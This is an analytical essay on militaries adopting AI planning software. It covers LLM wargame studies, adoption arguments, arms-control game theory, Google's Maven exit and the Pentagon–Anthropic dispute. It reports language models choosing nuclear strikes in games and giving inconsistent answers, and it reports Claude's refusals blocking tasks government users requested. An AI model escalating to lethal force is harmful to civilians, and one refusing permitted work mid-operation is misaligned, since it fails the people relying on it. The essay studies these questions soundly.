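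The language a model reasons in can affect how often it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. In a version where their side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. These rates don't predict advice in a real crisis, because the prompt told the models to win, didn't mention civilians and made launching the best move under the rules. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

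There is less evidence about what people would do in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The differences on the rest depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players or only state a team's decision. The models also failed to reflect how players' backgrounds and preferences would affect their choices.

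Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but the leaders in that comparison faced real consequences. Human players might also use nuclear weapons more readily than a president would, so his results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why models escalate.

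### The missing opponent

Evaluators in the DASH experiments judged whether plans were viable, but did not run them in a simulator and count the losses. The published results don't include what happened when anyone carried out the plans. The organisers supplied the data for the experiments, whereas a real enemy would try to feed the software decoys and false reports.

The largest omission is a live adversary who adapts to the software. None of the Air Force's accounts describes one. In the latest experiment, the rules of engagement changed while the staff were working, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said that the experiment focused on game theory, and that future trials would do the same and move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". But Henley does not mention anyone playing the enemy, and gives no performance figures. The AlphaDogfight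 pilot was a live opponent, but he had only five short fights in which to find a weakness.

An opponent could greatly change a score like 97%. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, retraining the defender's software alone sharply cut a plan's success rate.

Payne's games illustrate how an adversary might exploit a program's forecasts. In one 12-turn game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 4 treated this as a sign of weakening resolve in its written assessment and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won the game. Whether or not GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was part of a plan, a human enemy who had studied the software could deliberately create the same false impression.

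The Air Force could test for this without classified data. It could give one staff the planning tool, and give a second staff, playing the enemy, a copy of the tool and three weeks to study it, the same time Niemeijer had to study Ataraxos.

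## The argument that militaries will adopt this software whatever the protests

Militaries are buying planning software without waiting for trials against a live enemy, and many officers, lawyers and suppliers think that no protest will stop them. Most of them rely on some of these five premises:

1. The software gives its user a military advantage.
2. Rivals will have it.
3. Civilian companies will develop the underlying AI anyway.
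4. Nobody could verify that states were obeying a ban.
5. If a supplier refuses to work with the military, another will replace it.

People use these premises to support three conclusions of increasing strength. The first is that militaries will adopt planning software. The second is that they will connect it to weapons, so that an approved strike goes straight to the gun or drone that will carry it out. The third is that they will let the software order strikes that no person has approved. One can accept the first and reject the third, because adopting a program and removing the officer who checks it are separate decisions.

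### Who makes the argument

Anderson and Waxman made an early and detailed version of this argument, about weapons rather than planning software, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution. They called the advance of automation in war "frankly inevitable" and argued that a treaty against autonomous weapons would have little appeal for the states most likely to build them. They also argued that autonomy would arrive so gradually that states could never agree on which weapons the treaty covered, and that some members would cheat, helped by the technology's civilian uses. If autonomous weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, they added, a ban would lose that benefit.

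Anderson and Waxman also described how the human role might shrink. At first, a small armed robot detects a possible threat and a soldier decides whether to fire (consent mode). In the next version, the robot fires unless the soldier objects (veto mode). A later version needs permission only when the predicted harm to civilians exceeds a set level. If the enemy can jam the radio link, designers may remove the link and have the robot rely on its programming. Even so, Anderson and Waxman expected fully autonomous weapons to remain rare for the foreseeable future, and they thought regulation was both possible and desirable. Their essay therefore supports the third conclusion only for some weapons and some kinds of fighting.

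In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS applied similar reasoning to software that directs large numbers of drones. It compared the advantage of building such software first with that of building the first nuclear weapon. It warned that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. CSIS wants US forces to experiment with autonomy in their own exercises, and expects people to end up supervising the software (on the loop) rather than approving each action (in the loop).

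Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that British speakers made this case at an event hosted by the Alan Turing Institute. "It really is a race", said Major General Rupert Jones, who thinks a side that decides faster can gain momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. Henry Gates of Helsing, a defence AI company, said that a country without such weapons would have little influence over the rules for them. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu called keeping someone in the loop as warfare speeds up "a choice to lose", although he also said that AI must outperform people at applying the law of war before anyone delegates authority to it.

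Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the same panel, opposed Dear's policy but partly shared his prediction. She said the purpose of these systems is to take people further out of the loop, so a demand for meaningful human control will always be in tension with them. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* calls a ban "unachievable" and warns that unethical states and armed groups will adapt civilian systems in the meantime.

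Some of the people who make the argument also sell the software. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, saying that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. It also reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies won several Pentagon contracts. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims about rivals, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

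### What each premise supports

The Air Force trials partly support the premise that the software brings an advantage. The software planned faster than the staff, but officers still had to correct some of its plans, which favours adopting the software and keeping the officers. Dropping the authorisation step brings a further advantage only when approval causes the delay. In the invented strike cell, checking 60 proposals takes three hours of work, so a force could keep up by assigning three officers instead of one. Extra officers would not help if a missile were seconds away.

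A military may also adopt software that gives it no advantage. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, an intelligence system meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks and the locations of senior leaders. The Soviet intelligence service judged its officers by how much information they sent in, so they filled the system with worthless reports. Commanders may adopt a program because they believe it gives them an advantage, and might do so even after a poor trial.

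Militaries have good reason to want planning software if their rivals have it, but they have reason to drop human authorisation only if their rivals drop it and gain by doing so. Scharre says that the Chinese officers he talks to are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it, or to be "above the loop". He also worries that China's military may take more risks with testing because it feels behind.

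Civilian companies supply much of the technology. North American companies and investors put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018), a Washington think tank. But a civilian language model doesn't come with military data, a connection to artillery or the authority to fire. The availability of civilian AI therefore makes the first conclusion much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the third hardly more likely.

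The argument also assumes that another company will replace one that refuses. If so, a military can get its software built, but it still decides whether that software must wait for an officer's approval. A later section covers what refusals have changed in practice.

Arms control agreements on military AI would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but Scharre points out that to learn who controls a weapon, they would have to examine a country's software and operations, which it won't open to a rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Anderson, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that even a moratorium would mainly attract the states that have invested least in such weapons.

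Verification may become more practical. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that nuclear inspectors faced some of the same problems, including protecting secrets and tracking items with civilian uses. States might accept more burdensome checks if they came to see AI as a more pressing danger. For now, a promise to have a human approve every strike would be about as hard to verify as a ban on planning software. The premise that compliance is hard to verify therefore bears on all three conclusions, but only when a state's restraint depends on what its rivals do.

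### When restraint pays

Game theory can make that condition more precise. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to adopt the software. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. A therefore does better by adopting whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think adoption is unavoidable usually have something like it in mind.

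The second table differs in only two values. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 to each side, and adopting alone is worth 3.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A adopts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A on average, while adopting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Refraining is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 1/2. The threshold depends on the numbers in the table. If a state that refrained alone got 0 instead of 1, p would have to be above 2/3.

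The two games differ in whether a state would rather be the only one with the software or have neither side possess it. That preference depends on how large the sole adopter's lead is, how long it lasts, and how much the software harms its own user through accidents, wrongful strikes and unwanted escalation.

A common argument for bans leaves this comparison out. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* reports that militaries gave up blinding lasers partly because they came to believe they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. But in both tables each state does better if neither adopts than if both do, and in the first table both still adopt. Evidence that having the weapon alone isn't worth much could change a state's choice. Experts who met in 1991 had some evidence of this for lasers, as they expected developed countries to be the only owners for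 20 or 30 years at most.

Planning software that advises a staff probably fits the first table, because faster planning helps whether or not the enemy has it, and officers can reject bad plans. Removing the authorisation step is more likely to fit the second, because nobody would be left to reject bad plans, and a mistaken strike could kill civilians or start a larger war. Missile defence is an exception, since a ship that waits for approval may be hit before it can fire.

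In the second game, verification can give each side the confidence it needs to refrain. In the first, a state does better by adopting even when it is certain its rival will refrain, so verification isn't enough if the states choose only once. Verification can help if they choose again every year and a state that catches the other adopting responds by adopting permanently.

Suppose each state values a result next year at 90% of the same result this year. Permanent mutual restraint, at 3 a year, is then worth 30. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival responds and 2 a year afterwards. That comes to about 29.4 if the rival responds after six years and 30.4 if it responds after seven. A state therefore gains from cheating only if it can hide it for about seven years, which would be hard with missile silos but may be possible with software.

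### What militaries have adopted

Wartime demand has brought planning software into use very quickly. As US forces began to deploy for the 1991 Gulf War, a programme manager at the contractor BBN Technologies thought of a program to help plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. It became the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. According to Hedberg (2002), DARPA's director said that DART paid back the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cites a larger claim by the US Commerce Department, that DART had repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over 30 years.

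The command in charge of the airlift worked with a national laboratory on another program like DART. The new program began to support the command's schedulers within three months, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*. The airlift averaged more than 100 missions a day.

Good schedules didn't guarantee delivery. Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003) reports that much of the equipment never reached the units it was meant for. Thousands of containers were stuck at ports, and many were listed in the paperwork only as "general cargo". The military found the programs useful enough to adopt, but they planned transport, so their success is weak evidence about whether software should approve strikes.

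In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave the Maven Smart System a more permanent place by making it a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a formally established programme. CSIS describes Maven as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. But the Navy and the Air Force have their own versions of that effort, and the Army is building a separate command system even though it has a Maven contract. So even if adoption is very likely, it may be slow and disorganised.

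Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added functions as the troops needed them, including ways to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. Russia has effectively shelved a command system it had worked on for 20 years, which CSIS contrasts with tools that grew out of what soldiers needed at the front, but it is building a system similar to Delta called Svod.

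Both countries have adopted the software but kept a human decision in most strikes. CSIS reports that a typical mission still takes three to six people per small attack drone, including a commander who decides whether to strike. Less is known about China. According to an Australian war college paper in The Forge (2023), open sources suggest that the Chinese and Russian militaries are both developing planning processes that use AI, but the details are secret.

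The United States also plans to spend more on autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. The larger figure is only a request, and the group buys drones, so it is better evidence for the spread of weapons that software could direct than for that of planning software.

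On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). According to the National Law Review, the president could set it up under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress might have to pass a law to give it the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. A memo of 30 November approved the command's mission and set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

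### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre expects militaries to keep automating, but in an October 2025 interview he said that this is "clearly not an arms race". Scholars use that term for two countries that drive each other to abnormally high defence spending. He cited a Bloomberg estimate from a few years earlier that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget.

The $54 billion request has weakened that part of his case. It is 30 times the $1.8 billion that, according to Transformer, the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024, although the two figures cover different things.

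Scharre's other reasons don't depend on the budget. He argued in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He estimates that American and Chinese companies are at most about a year apart, while the US military is at least five years behind the companies. A slightly better model is therefore worth little to a military, which gains more by finding good uses for AI. Scharre also thinks belief in a race is dangerous, because it could lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the wider AI race with China isn't worth running either.

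Scharre takes the pressure for speed seriously, however. In an interview, Rodriguez asked him why militaries would take humans out of the loop when they say they want to keep them in. Scharre recalled a question from Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, about how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. He thinks results on the battlefield will settle the matter. He expects it to take 30 or 40 years before large-scale fighting is too fast for people to manage, but much less time in cyberspace. He also insists that militaries still have choices about how they use the technology.

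### Weapons that states gave up

Protest has stopped at least one weapon that was close to entering service, the blinding laser, a portable weapon that could permanently destroy a soldier's sight. In 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked as a lawyer at the Red Cross, recounts what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In spring 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was due to go into production that year.

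In January 1995 the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any treaty on blinding lasers. Its military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was legal, according to Human Rights Watch. The Red Cross, veterans' groups and medical associations campaigned for a ban, and in May Human Rights Watch published details of the American lasers. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary. On 1 September the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and backed the treaty negotiations.

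On 13 October 1995, states agreed on a treaty banning blinding laser weapons. Countries expected to oppose it stayed silent, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Twenty years later, no state had used such a laser in war.

However, the treaty required militaries to give up very little. They kept their lasers for aiming weapons and measuring distance, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) adds that lasers which dazzle people temporarily can often do the same job as blinding ones. She combined her own historical research with another scholar's to list 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies aren't already using it, the ban has a clear scope, and violations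 are detectable. She thinks only one of the 12, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch replies that a ban is more urgent because these weapons are revolutionary. That may be true, but the same quality would make the states developing them reluctant to agree to a ban. Crootof's conditions favour a ban on planning software even less, because thousands of staff could use it for ordinary office work as well as for targeting.

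States have restrained other weapons too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. It also cites restraint without a formal agreement on neutron bombs and on anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris. It acknowledges that even the most successful bans have not stopped rogue governments or terrorists. Scharre says countries have looked at landmines differently since Russia invaded Ukraine.

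Anderson and Waxman accept that the ban on poison gas has been very effective, but they consider the landmine treaty an exception. They think prohibitions more often erode while rules on how to use the weapons survive, as happened with submarines and military aircraft. Crootof also thinks states may regulate what they won't prohibit. Under a rule requiring human authorisation, militaries could keep their planning software, so they would give up much less than under a ban, although violations would still be hard to detect.

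States may not need to verify such a rule if following it is in their own interest. Scharre points out that the United States would not want biological weapons even if other countries secretly had them, because they could infect its own people. Neither payoff table fits such a weapon, because a state is better off refraining whatever its rival does. He makes the same argument about automating nuclear launches. If the United States thinks this is unwise, another country's decision to do it is no reason to follow. Whether the argument also holds for ordinary strikes depends largely on how many of the software's mistakes an officer would catch and how much time the officer has to do so.

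## What refusals by companies and their staff have changed

People who think adoption is unavoidable expect another company to step in whenever one refuses to work with the military. Two American cases test that expectation. Google gave up a contract to analyse drone video in 2018 after its staff protested. In 2026 the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, because the company would not lift two limits on how the military could use them.

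A refusal leaves a military without software only if the replacement takes longer to arrive than the old supplier takes to leave. In a hypothetical case where a new supplier needs eight months to match the old one, and the old one stays for six, the military has a two-month gap. A supplier can also stay and insist on conditions, but the military can avoid them by switching to a rival that doesn't impose them.

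### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System later grew out of it. Google supplied some of the image recognition. In April 2018 The New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,000 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. Within weeks about 4,000 employees had signed the letter and about a dozen had resigned.

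On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The following week Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The staff had won most of what they asked of Google, but they couldn't bind other companies, and the Pentagon had nine months to find new suppliers. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril had won work on Maven. It also reported that the company taking over Google's part would still run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. By December 2019 Palantir had taken over Google's role, according to Business Insider. We can't tell from these dates whether the first replacement software was as good as Google's,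 so the refusal may have left the Pentagon with worse software for a time, even if it caused little delay.

The protest may also have influenced the Pentagon's own rules. An advisory board began work on ethical principles for military AI soon after Google's announcement, and the Pentagon adopted five of them in February 2020. One is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles did not require a human to approve each strike, and the board might have written them without any protest.

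The letter changed company policy for nearly seven years, until Google removed its pledge in February 2025, as it had always been free to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

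### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic accepted military work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By barring autonomous warfare, the company in effect set its own rule that a human must authorise force wherever the Pentagon used Claude in a weapon.

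Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed it.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian The Pentagon Anthropic Ruling* quotes his strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

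On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be calling Claude a danger in one case and essential in the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon gave its units 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Claude.

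The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limit. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, consider it still an open question whether that is the company, the executive, the courts or Congress.

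US forces kept using Claude after the break, mainly through Maven, and relied on it heavily for targeting in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Hegseth had told the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The military had therefore moved its war work to other models in under nine months, and it still had Claude for much of that time.

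### Unreliable models and tools that commanders can't depend on

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company set its limits because it knew how these particular models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how commanders run operations. Jensen and colleagues got inconsistent answers from language models, which gives this worry some support. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", according to an account of the February meeting that the government did not dispute.

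The argument supports a limit that lasts until the models improve, but it is less clear why Anthropic should decide when they have improved enough. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The Pentagon worried that after a commander had built an operation around the software, the model might decline a request partway through, or the supplier might object that the contract forbids the mission. Troops could then be in danger before the dispute was settled. According to the appeals court opinion described in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. Michael also stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had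 wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a limit. A commander with a missile minutes away would not have time to wait for them to answer.

Anthropic denied wanting any say in operations. It offered a clause stating that the licence gave it no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to sworn testimony quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. The refusals the government cited most often in Lin's court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security agencies.

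There had also been a quarrel over a real operation, after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a military software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. Even so, a commander who heard about the executive's question might reasonably have wondered how Anthropic would respond to the next operation.

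The two sides also describe the terms differently. Michael said in November that Anthropic forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, while RedState reports that the company allowed weapons development.

Both sides assume in their arguments that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude therefore frees commanders from Anthropic's restrictions but still leaves them with an unpredictable model. That is a reason to want a human decision before a strike, whichever company supplies the software.

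### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results within a month.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company which openly insists on contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

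On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", RedState reports. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the disputed contract term, not the company's public statements. The two courts therefore applied different laws and also disagreed about why the government acted.

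Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even if the restrictions are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could apply to a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*)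 predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban, but the military exclusion remains in effect.

### The terms that rivals accepted

In the February meeting, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

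That resembles Anthropic's limit but is much weaker, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. Anthropic's limit would have applied even where the directive allows an autonomous weapon.

The agreement also reportedly included a technical "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. If the layer can block a request, it closely resembles the restrictions that the appeals court counted as manipulation. The Pentagon could then, in principle, use the same law against OpenAI if the two fell out. Under Hegseth's January rule, any other company that signs a new AI contract with the Pentagon must also accept "any lawful use".

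### What the June memorandum added

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the national security agencies that turned the issues in the Anthropic dispute into general contract rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), officials can waive this requirement for up to a year and must report each waiver to the president's advisers.

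Suppliers must also be unable to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz add that agencies are to bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that no single company can delay them.

The ban on disabling would have changed little for Anthropic, which already had no access to deployed models. The rule on ending contracts is a greater threat to a company in its position, because a company might break it just by repeatedly refusing the government's terms. The rule requires repeated conduct, so a single refusal may not be enough.

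These contract rules do not prevent the military from building its own off switch. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring systems that the government can cut off as soon as they go wrong. But the supplier can no longer act as an outside check, so the military's own staff have to notice a fault and act on it. There is a sensible reason to deny the supplier a remote switch, since an enemy who broke into the company could misuse it.

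The memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful" monitoring of US citizens with advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This doesn't address Anthropic's objection that existing law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. In Amodei's example, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*, the government can buy data about ordinary Americans and have AI assemble it into profiles without a warrant. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Trump left the limits on autonomous weapons to a later revision of the directive.

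Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He also questions what the country gains by giving up the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

### Whether protest slowed adoption

In both cases the refusal mainly moved the work to other companies. Any delay was probably a matter of months. Maven had new suppliers by the time Google's contract ended, and in 2026 it became a permanent programme in the same month that the Pentagon began removing Claude. This supports the premise that a military can replace a supplier when several companies make similar products, but it is weaker evidence that a military could do so when only one company can build the technology.

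A refusal would matter more if every capable company joined it. If four companies could do the work and each independently had a one-in-two chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Coordination would improve those odds, and some employees have tried to support other companies' refusals. In March 2026, staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, Google had already dropped the pledge its own staff had won.

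Punishing the first company to refuse makes it harder for companies to refuse together. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 and at least half of its business with the Pentagon and defence contractors. It could survive those losses because most of its customers were outside the defence sector and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, according to the figure CNBC used. A company that depends on defence contracts could not take the same risk.

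Refusals have done even less to change the conditions under which the military uses AI. Anthropic's limits applied for about two years, and no public evidence shows that they altered a strike. Google's pledge restrained only Google. The standard contract terms now favour the Pentagon, although it may have wanted them even without the refusals, since Hegseth required "any lawful use" more than six weeks before his ultimatum.

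Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful surveillance and the revised rules for autonomous weapons into defence and intelligence legislation. A legal limit would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

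## How human authorisation is built into weapons and command systems

Even if Congress required a human to approve every strike, engineers and commanders would still have to decide how the approval works. The mechanism could be a key that cuts the electricity to a launcher, a setting in a program, or a rule that one officer must ask another for permission. Two weapons can therefore both have a human in the loop but give that person very different amounts of control.

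### The parts of an authorisation step

An authorisation step defines who may decide, what they approve, what information they see, how long the approval lasts, how someone can withdraw it, and what happens if nobody answers.

The person who fires a weapon may not be the one who decides to use it. In a crew operating Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, one officer decides whether to engage and an assistant fires the missile, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The decision can also move to another organisation. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for permission, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Hawley is an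 Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years.

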